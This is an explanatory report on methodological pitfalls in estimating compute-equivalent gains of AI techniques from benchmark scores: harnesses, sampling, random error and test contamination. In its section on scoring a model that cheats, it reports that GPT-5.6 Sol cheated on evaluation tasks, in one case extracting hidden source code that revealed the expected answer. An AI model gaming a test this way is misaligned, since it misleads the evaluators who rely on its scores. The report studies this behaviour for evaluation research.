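Chain of thought shows a similar pattern. On mathematical problems, Wei and colleagues saw clear benefits only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters, while small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found little or no benefit below 13 billion parameters. But the benefit may not keep growing with model size, since on tasks other than AQuA it was about the same at 52 and 175 billion parameters. The threshold also depends on the task, since PaLM-8B benefited on letter joining.

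Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale used in the original paper and did not extrapolate to larger models. Their survey therefore compares Toolformer at 6 billion parameters with chain of thought at 62 billion. If most techniques help larger models more, those tested on large models will look better than those tested on small ones. Applying the gains to current models is even riskier, because developers now train many models to reason step by step, so prompting them to do so adds less.

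### When the larger model's compute is unknown

Orca is a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters that researchers at Microsoft fine-tuned on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Orca took 8.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, but OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. They assumed GPT-3.5 took more than GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and less than 2 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. That would mean GPT-3.5 used between 4 and 24 times as much compute as Orca, and they chose the geometric midpoint, about 10.

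The models also differ in ways unrelated to this guess. ChatGPT is not really a plain model because it had extensive post-training of its own, which makes Orca's gain look smaller. Orca's base model had about 77 tokens per parameter, which also makes the gain look smaller. Differences in architecture and pre-training data could push the estimate either way. Orca also learned from GPT-4, which had more than 200 times Orca's compute, and none of that compute counts towards C. The technique can therefore help a small developer catch up, but it can't improve the largest models, which have no better model to learn from.

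Nobody can work out the net effect of these differences from the published scores. Uncertainty about compute is easier to handle, because a researcher can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values and report both results. For Orca, the researcher would report a gain of 4 to 24 instead of 10, and warn that the true value could lie outside that range if the assumed compute limits are wrong.

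The same guess about GPT-3.5's compute affects other estimates, including the one for LATS. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, so the lower bound on the gain from LATS is GPT-4's compute divided by GPT-3.5's. Davidson and colleagues used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 here, but their figure for Orca implies about 8 × 10²³. The table shows both results for three values of GPT-3.5's compute, with GPT-4's set at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

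| Assumed compute for GPT-3.5 (FLOP) | Gain for Orca | Lower bound for LATS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ | 4 | 67 |
| 8 × 10²³ | 10 | 25 |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 24 | 10 |

A higher value for GPT-3.5 raises Orca's gain and lowers the bound for LATS, so the two can't both be at the top of their ranges. Anyone who combines such estimates should use the same value for a model throughout, then repeat the whole calculation with other values.

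If the gain comes from a scaling curve, its uncertainty may be larger than the uncertainty in the inputs, as it was for LATS on HotpotQA, or smaller, as it was for process supervision. In the process supervision comparison, the large models had roughly 200 times the compute of the small ones. If the true ratio is anywhere from 100 to 400, the gain only varies from about 6 to 11.

### Holding the underlying model constant

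Researchers can find out how much these mismatches matter by rebuilding older systems on the same underlying model. *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Zou and Cheung, 2024) does this for programs that work out which expressions in a text, such as "the senator" and "she", refer to the same person, thing or event. Published scores on the main benchmark, OntoNotes, had risen from 76.9 to 83.3 in about five years, while researchers had also switched to stronger language models as the starting point for their systems.

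The team first rebuilt five systems and reproduced their published scores to within 0.2 points. They then gave four of the systems the same language model, DeBERTa-large, and tuned all four over the same range of settings. These settings included the length of training, because the oldest system had originally trained for 20 passes over the data and the newest for 129. The table compares the oldest of the four, C2F, with the newest, LingMess.

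| Comparison | C2F | LingMess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 76.9 | 81.4 | 4.5 |
| Same language model | 80.8 | 81.7 | 0.9 |
| Same language model and tuning | 81.2 | 81.7 | 0.5 |

The published scores come from a different part of the benchmark than the controlled ones, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Even so, about 4 of the 4.5 points seem to have come from the language model and the tuning. Anyone estimating from the published scores would have attributed those 4 points to the newer design.

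The remaining advantage also depended on the test. C2F did best of the four on OntoGUM, which covers other kinds of text, but worst on GAP, a test of pronouns in Wikipedia. Porada (2025) reports more generally in his thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, that coreference benchmarks can rank the same systems differently.

The fifth system, Link-Append, had the highest published score, 83.3, with a language model of 13 billion parameters. It needs a different type of language model from the other four, so Porada and colleagues could match it only for size. With 1.2 billion parameters it scored 66.5, far below the four smaller systems. LingMess with 1.5 billion parameters scored 82.5, the same as a competing system with 11 billion. Link-Append's accuracy rises sharply in much larger models, so its low score at 1.2 billion parameters does not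 necessarily mean the design is poor. The team lacked the resources to train any of the systems at 13 billion parameters.

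## Differences in how the tests were run

Two groups can test the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores because they chose to run the test differently. The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | How it changes the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a particular answer format helps some models and hurts others. |
| Worked examples | A few solved questions show the model what the task is and how to lay out its answer. |
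| Sampling temperature | At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token. Higher values add randomness, which can raise or lower the average score and makes single runs less reliable. |
| Number of attempts | Counting the best or most common of several answers usually raises the score. |
| Token budget | A low limit cuts off long answers before the model reaches a result. |
| Tools | A calculator or code interpreter lets the model solve questions it would otherwise get wrong. |
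| Harness (the software around the model) | It controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. |
| Answer extraction | A strict script may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". |
| Scoring | Groups differ on partial credit, time-outs and cheating. |

The number of attempts per question can greatly affect the score. A model with a 30% chance of solving each question scores about 30% with one attempt, but about 97% if it gets ten attempts and any correct one counts. Real models gain less, because they fail some questions on every attempt. Averaging the ten attempts instead leaves the score at about 30% but makes it more precise. In a paper, "ten samples" without further detail could refer to either method.

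Token budgets mostly affect models that reason at length. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, gave 11 open models the same task with a limit of 1,500 tokens and again with 8,000. Eight produced a valid answer only with the higher limit. An earlier version of the study described models from two Chinese developers as inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that finding because the most likely cause was his own software, which stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds.

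### Prompts that help one model and hurt another

A new prompt can change the difference between two models' scores because its effect varies from model to model. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested six models on mathematics problems in Bangla. Prompting them to reason step by step improved most of their scores, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instant fell from 90% to 67%. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt to reconsider the answer raised one model's score on MATH by 6 points and lowered another's by 4, changing the gap between them by about 10 points.

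*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) studied eight such choices, using 26 models and 80 tasks in four languages. The models all had 2 billion parameters and the same architecture, and differed only in their training data. For six Norwegian models, the paper compared two set-ups that a careful group might reasonably choose. Both put five worked examples in the prompt. One measured the probability the model gave to the full text of each possible answer, and counted how often the correct answer scored highest. The other listed the answers with letters and recorded the probability the model gave to the correct letter. The set-ups also averaged and rescaled the results differently. They ranked the six models largely in reverse order, with 12 of the 15 possible pairs changing places and the best training data under one set-up coming last under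 the other.

Since no one knows the true ranking, Qian and colleagues judged each set-up by whether its scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. For the small models, full-text answers beat the other formats in 76% of comparisons, while lettered answers did so in only 20%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. The researchers considered this change only suggestive because they tested so few large models, but it fits earlier evidence that small models have not yet learned to use lettered options.

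The test format matters for compute-equivalent gains because the calculation compares models of different sizes. If only the larger plain models can handle the format, the plain models' scaling curve will be too steep and the estimated gain too small. But a technique that only teaches a small model the format could appear to be worth a lot of compute. Testing both models with the same set-up does not solve either problem.

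### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

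| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to retain earlier discoveries. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

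OpenAI had already tried these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning both features on raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth of the previous amount. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also showed a gain.

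At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. The technology site TNW, which had published this comparison itself, corrects it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness for both models, the difference is 55 points, which is still a very large improvement. About 37 of the reported 92 points came from the harness.

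The harness also affects how much other techniques, such as longer reasoning, appear to help. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised Astra's score by 45 points with the Standard harness, but by less than 1 point with the Provider Adapter, where the score had almost no room to improve.

Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different developers, and the Provider Adapter as a test of what a model can do with the features built for it. An evaluator who wants to know what users could achieve with Astra needs the Provider Adapter score. A researcher studying post-training enhancements may be interested in the harness itself. In that case, OpenAI's two scores for Sol are useful evidence, because only the memory features changed between them.

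### Scoring a model that cheats

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimated how long each task takes a human expert and then fitted a curve to each model's results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends on how METR counts such attempts:

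| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do, and leaving it out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The scoring rule also affects Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is more than ten times higher. METR also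 believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats, so another group could get different results even with the same scoring rule.

More ordinary scoring choices cause similar problems. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that published BLEU scores, a common measure of translation quality, are not comparable because groups process the text differently before scoring it. It also cites a finding that language models used as judges favour an answer by 5 to 15 points because of its position in the prompt.

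A benchmark can also change while keeping its name, so that results from before and after the change come from different tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, removed 15 old ones and updated the definition or human time estimate of 53 others.

### Retesting published gains under one set-up

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much the test set-up affects small reasoning models' scores, then retested published improvements under standard conditions. In the original papers, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and runs per score from 1 to 64.

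For the first part, they tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, changing one condition at a time: AIME'24 (30 questions), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). The table shows the largest effects they reported.

| What changed | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed (the starting point for the model's random choices) | 15 points on AIME'24, 13 on AMC'23 |
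| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 6 for a 7-billion one |
| Harness | none for one model, 4.5 points for another |

Low output limits reduced scores. Leaving out the chat template, the standard markers around a question, also reduced them, especially for models trained to follow instructions.

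Some of the differences in the table are probably random. If each cluster's result was the average of ten runs, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points. The harness effect of 4.5 points is four answers out of 90, so chance could explain it too.

For the second part, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models on six benchmarks with one harness. They tuned the temperature and top-p for each model, ran AIME and AMC ten times, and ran the larger benchmarks three times. The next table compares some of the models with the ones they were built from.

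| Model | Training method | AIME'24 (points) | AIME'25 (points) | MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| STILL-3 | reinforcement learning | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
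| OpenThinker-7B | fine-tuning on worked solutions | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

The first four models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from a larger reasoning model. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks among the models built on it with reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). Reinforcement learning helped plain models more, as with Oat-Zero, but the results were mostly no better than those from the developer's own instruction training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions gave large improvements that usually held up on new questions. Several models improved on AIME'24 but not on the newer AIME'25, possibly because of leaked questions or overfitting to the older test.

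The paper's verdict on reinforcement learning may be slightly harsh. Its main chart compares each improvement with the spread of single runs of the original model, but an average of ten runs varies much less. STILL-3's 6-point improvement on AIME'24 is about 2.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a random error), so different seeds alone probably don't explain it. However, STILL-3 improved by less than 2 points on each of the other five benchmarks, so the evidence that it is better at mathematics in general is weak.

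Results that later failed to replicate would have seriously distorted a literature-based estimate. The reported improvements for the three Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points. If plain models gain 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, roughly the slope used for LATS, those improvements equal a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 to 10. In the retest, the three models improved by only 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME'24, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.0 to 1.5.

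The study covers only small models and mathematics, so the share of gains that fail a retest may differ elsewhere. But the retest mostly lowered the reported figures, and research groups have a reason to adjust the set-up until their own method does well. Averaging over many papers would not remove errors that mostly run in one direction.

### Random error and its size in compute

Even with identical set-ups, a score from a short test contains considerable random error. For a model that answers a proportion p of all possible questions correctly, the standard error on a test of n questions is:

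standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On a 30-question test with an expected score of 50%, the standard error is about 9 points. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 15 points, an error of that size multiplies or divides the estimated gain by 10^(9/15), or about 4. But the gain depends on the difference between two scores. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, which corresponds to a factor of about 7 in the estimated gain.

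The next table gives the error for tests of different lengths when both models score around 50%. In 95% of cases, the estimated gain will be too high or too low by at most the factor in the last column. This assumes that the slope is exactly 15 and that there are no other sources of error.

| Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | 95% factor for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
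| 30 | 9.1 points | 12.9 points | 49 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 4.5 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 |

On a 30-question test, a technique with a true gain of 5 could appear to have a gain of anywhere from 0.1 to about 240.

Repeating the test and averaging the scores removes only part of this error. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run. The choice of questions contributes 6.7 points, since a different 30 might have been easier or harder for the model. The two parts combine as squares, so they don't add up to 8.3. Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 points to about 1.5 but leaves the 6.7 unchanged.

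Random errors in the scores are as likely to be upward as downward, so the median of many independent estimates across techniques would be about right. The mean would be too high because converting scores to compute gives upward errors more weight, as it does with errors in the slope. It would be about seven times too high with 30-question tests and about a third too high with 200-question tests.

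### Testing both models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of that error disappears from the difference. Only the questions on which the models disagree affect the comparison. If the enhanced model alone solves b questions and the plain model alone solves c, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

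Suppose the enhanced model solves 110 out of 200 questions and the plain model solves 100, a difference of 5 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 5.0 points. If the enhanced model solved 20 questions that the plain model missed, and the plain model solved 10 that the enhanced model missed, the paired standard error is 2.7 points. At the same slope as before, the gain is about 2.2 in both cases, but the paired calculation narrows the 95% interval from 0.5–9.7 to 0.95–4.9.

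Published tables rarely allow this calculation because they give only the totals. Scores of 110 and 100 could involve anywhere from 10 to 190 disagreements, so the paired standard error could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.9 points. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation published since 1981. One recurring complaint in those papers is that reporting only the score hides failures on individual examples.

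Sarkar's study shows how much scores can depend on the exact questions. He ranked eight open models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt in repeated runs. One model from the developer MiniMax scored 0.96 and another 0.70, but they completed different prompts. On the only two prompts both completed, each scored 1.00.

He then redrew the set of prompts at random 10,000 times and ranked all eight models on each draw. The bottom two kept their places in 99% and 86% of the usable draws, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Two reasonable rules for combining repeated measurements also gave different results for four of the eight models. The task is specialised and the sample is small, so these percentages do not apply to other rankings. However, many published rankings are also based on only a few dozen questions.

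Ten weeks after Sarkar's tests, the provider no longer offered four of the eight models, so nobody can run the full study again. Sarkar could still check whether many of the models' answers were correct because he had saved them. Readers who want to compare results from two papers question by question therefore often depend on what the original researchers saved and published.

### Checks a reader can make from the paper

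Readers can find many of these problems without running anything:

- **Who ran the baseline.** A score copied from another paper probably comes from a different set-up. If the group ran the baseline itself, compare its score with the one the model's developer reports. A much lower score suggests a poor set-up or a badly tuned baseline.
- **Version and harness.** Look for the benchmark's version or date, the harness, the tools and what the model could remember between steps.
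- **Attempts.** Check whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best of several answers, and whether both models had the same number.
- **Token limit.** Compare the limit with the typical length of an answer, and look for the share of answers that were cut off.
- **Failures.** Find out how the group counted cheating, time-outs and answers its script could not read.
- **Random error.** Calculate the standard error from the number of questions and convert it into compute. If the group published its answers to each question, use the paired formula.

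A comparison is not worth keeping if the two models were tested with different harnesses, tools, numbers of attempts or benchmark versions, and no source gives both models' scores under the same conditions. The same applies if the token limit cut off many of one model's answers. When a matching score exists, the reader can use it instead, as with Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

There are two exceptions. The first is when the difference is the technique under study, such as a new harness or majority voting. The second is when the plain model had the more generous set-up and still scored lower, in which case the lower bound remains valid, apart from random error.

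Readers should decide whether to keep a comparison before looking at the size of the gain, and should not discard one only because its result is uncertain. On a 30-question test, an improvement has to exceed about 25 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a survey that kept only significant results from such tests would contain no gain below about 49x, even if every technique in it had a true gain of 5x.

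## Test questions seen in training, and training aimed at the test

Even if two groups run a benchmark the same way, training may have prepared one model for it better than the other. One reason is contamination, which means that the training data includes test questions. Developers train language models on web text, and many benchmarks are on the web with their answers. A developer may also have trained a model on thousands of similar questions, which can raise the score just as much even if the training data contains none of the test questions.

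### Leaked questions, reworded questions and practice

Exact leakage means the training data contains a test question word for word, with or without the answer. Developers usually look for it by searching for long runs of words that appear in both the training data and the benchmark. Paraphrased leakage, where the training data contains a reworded version of the question, is harder to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of search misses paraphrases, and that test material also reaches models through datasets derived from a benchmark.

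A developer can also train a model on the kind of task in the test without using any of the test's questions, for example by adding multiple-choice quizzes to the pre-training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. New questions of the same kind can help distinguish practice from leakage, because a model that memorised answers loses its advantage on them, while a model that practised the task keeps it. The distinction is less clear when a training problem is a test problem with different names and numbers.

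Careful developers now check for all of these overlaps. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with a similar meaning. Such a check covers only the data a team adds, not the data already used to train its starting model.

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, showed how much exact leakage can inflate scores. They trained very small models on the public test sets of nine of the ten tests in HELM-lite, a Stanford benchmark collection. One model with 69 million parameters scored 88.5% on MMLU, while the best score on the public leaderboard, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 80.9%. On OpenBookQA, the test they had left out, the small model scored 0%. Guessing would give about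 25%, so the model probably wasn't producing answers in the expected form. Anyone who took the two MMLU scores at face value would credit the small model with an enormous compute-equivalent gain.

### How leakage changes a gain

Suppose that a model would answer 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly without any leaks. A fifth of the questions leaked into its training data, and it answers 90% of those correctly. Its measured accuracy is:

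0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the extra eight points look like a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(8/15), or about 3.4, even though the model uses no new technique. The error is larger when the scaling curve is flatter. Plain PaLM gains 4 points on MATH per tenfold increase in compute, and at that slope eight extra points would look like a gain of 100.

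A gain depends on two scores, so the distortion depends on how the two models' exposure to the test questions differs. Suppose the plain model's true accuracy is 50% and the enhanced model's is 60%, which is a true gain of 4.6 at a slope of 15. The table shows what happens if a fifth of the questions leak and any model that saw them answers 90% of them correctly.

| Which model saw the leaked questions | Enhanced model's score | Plain model's score | Apparent gain |
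|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 50% | 4.6 |
| Only the enhanced model | 66% | 50% | 12 |
| Only the plain model | 60% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Both | 66% | 58% | 3.4 |

If both models saw the leaked fifth of the questions in training, they do equally well on it, so the technique can only make a difference on the rest. The difference in their scores falls by a fifth, from 10 to 8, which makes the apparent gain slightly too low. But if all the plain models on the scaling curve saw the same questions, the slope also falls by a fifth, from 15 to 12, and the estimate returns to 10^(8/12), or 4.6, the same as without leakage.

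Exposure to test questions is most likely to be equal for prompting and scaffolding, provided that the smaller and larger models come from one family with the same training data. Fine-tuning adds data only to the enhanced model, so any test questions in that data inflate the gain. Exposure also depends on the models' age. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before releasing GSM8K in 2021, so the original GPT-3 can't have seen that test, but a newer enhanced model may have. This difference adds to the upward bias from comparing new enhanced models with old plain ones.

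The measured gain is also too high when a technique helps a model recall leaked answers that it could not retrieve before, even if the enhanced and plain models had the same training data.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

By 2024, GSM8K was a standard test of mathematical reasoning, and many researchers suspected that models had been trained on its questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, 1,205 new problems in the same style. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because larger numbers are harder for models.

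GSM1k and GSM8K seem about equally difficult. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 points lower than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Plain PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose 29 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so an 8-point advantage would look like a gain equivalent to about 1.9 times the compute. Even that is fairly small next to the 5 to 30 times that Davidson and colleagues found for typical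 techniques.

Leaks explain only part of the drop. To look for memorisation, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a stronger relationship.) One of the models with the largest drops, a version of Mistral trained with reinforcement learning, assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though they assigned the questions a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

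A leak is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an inflated score. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data resembling the test, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. A model whose score drops on new problems may still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama-2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Comparing the two would still show a real advantage for Phi-2 for its size.

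### When every model gets the same practice

GSM1k can't reveal how much a developer has trained a model on school maths problems in general, because such training raises scores on both the old and new questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied this kind of practice in 56 plain models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, since around then developers started to describe pre-training methods that could amount to practice for benchmarks. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

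A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the point on the log scale where models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute.

To even out how much practice the models had had, they fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The table shows the newer models' advantage before and after this fine-tuning.

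| Test | Advantage as released (points) | Advantage after the same task training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, with lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, with lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

PaLM's slopes are 20 points for the science questions in MMLU and 29 for GSM8K. At those slopes, the newer models' original advantages would look like gains of about 2.3 and 4.6, respectively. Those advantages almost disappear once older and newer models receive the same task training.

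The format of the questions helps to show that the cause was practice rather than leaked answers. ARC and HellaSwag normally use full-text answers, and in that format the newer models led by about 1 point or less. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers with letters, the lead grew to more than 11 points. On MMLU, switching from letters to full text reduced the lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised answers should help in either format, so the newer models had probably just become better at choosing a letter.

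The researchers also produced the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Further task training for both groups cut the difference to 0.6 points on each test. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the adjustment hides real differences in some unexpected way.

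Giving every model the same task training also removed much of the apparent progress since November 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far the newer models had raised the best score at each level of compute. With equal task training, that improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. A yearly trend fitted to the original scores would have attributed gains from task training to better algorithms.

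Newer models still improved in some ways. Many are overtrained, which makes them cheaper to run, yet they matched older models at equal compute. Training on a task also makes a model more useful for that task. An evaluator who wants to know what a developer could achieve on one task with cheap fine-tuning should count that improvement, but it may not extend to other tasks, so a forecaster who treats the benchmark as a sign of general ability should exclude it.

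Giving models the same fine-tuning on a task also makes their scaling curves easier to fit. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, compute explained 95% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores, up from 63%. These models began to score above chance at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, down from 1.3 × 10²². Some of the flat curves that lead to extreme estimates of gains may reflect unfamiliarity with the task as much as a lack of ability.

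### Random rewards and the Qwen models

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward, some of which contained no information about the correct answer. The table shows the change in the model's score on MATH-500.

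| What training rewarded | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | +27.1 |
| Selected incorrect answers | +24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

A researcher who knew only the result of rewarding correct answers would calculate a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(29.1/15), or about 87, at a slope of 15. Random rewards are a better baseline here because they show what the training procedure does without useful feedback. Rewarding correct answers added only 7.7 points to that baseline, a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.3.

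Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models. They raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, the rewards not based on correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attributed the effect to leaked questions. They gave each model the first 60% of each question and counted how often it completed the rest word for word.

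| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions from the same partial text. Mathematical skill can't explain how a model reproduces the missing words of a question, so the reproduced wording is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. The check becomes less reliable when little text is missing. With 80% of each question visible, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions, which it can't have seen.

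It is harder to show that the leak caused the improvement from random rewards. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated calculations with 5 or 10 steps, and only correct rewards led to steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. But long calculations with decimals have little in common with MATH-500, and the reward for them depended on how close the answer was, so random rewards may have failed for other reasons. Wu and colleagues also found that part of the improvement on MATH-500 came from Qwen learning to cope with the standard chat template, which had initially lowered its score.

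Shao and colleagues focused on Qwen's tendency to write its reasoning as Python code, which it can't run. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. At those accuracies, even raising the share to 100% would add only about 11.5 points, so more frequent code can't explain the whole 21.4 points unless the code answers also became more accurate.

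Both explanations can rely on clipping, a limit on how much the training algorithm changes a token's probability in one update. If the limit is 20% and a token already has a probability of 85%, its probability can't rise enough to reach the limit, because a 20% increase would take it to 102%. According to the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, clipping can therefore strengthen what a model already tends to do, even when the rewards contain no information. Those tendencies could include useful habits, memorised answers or both.

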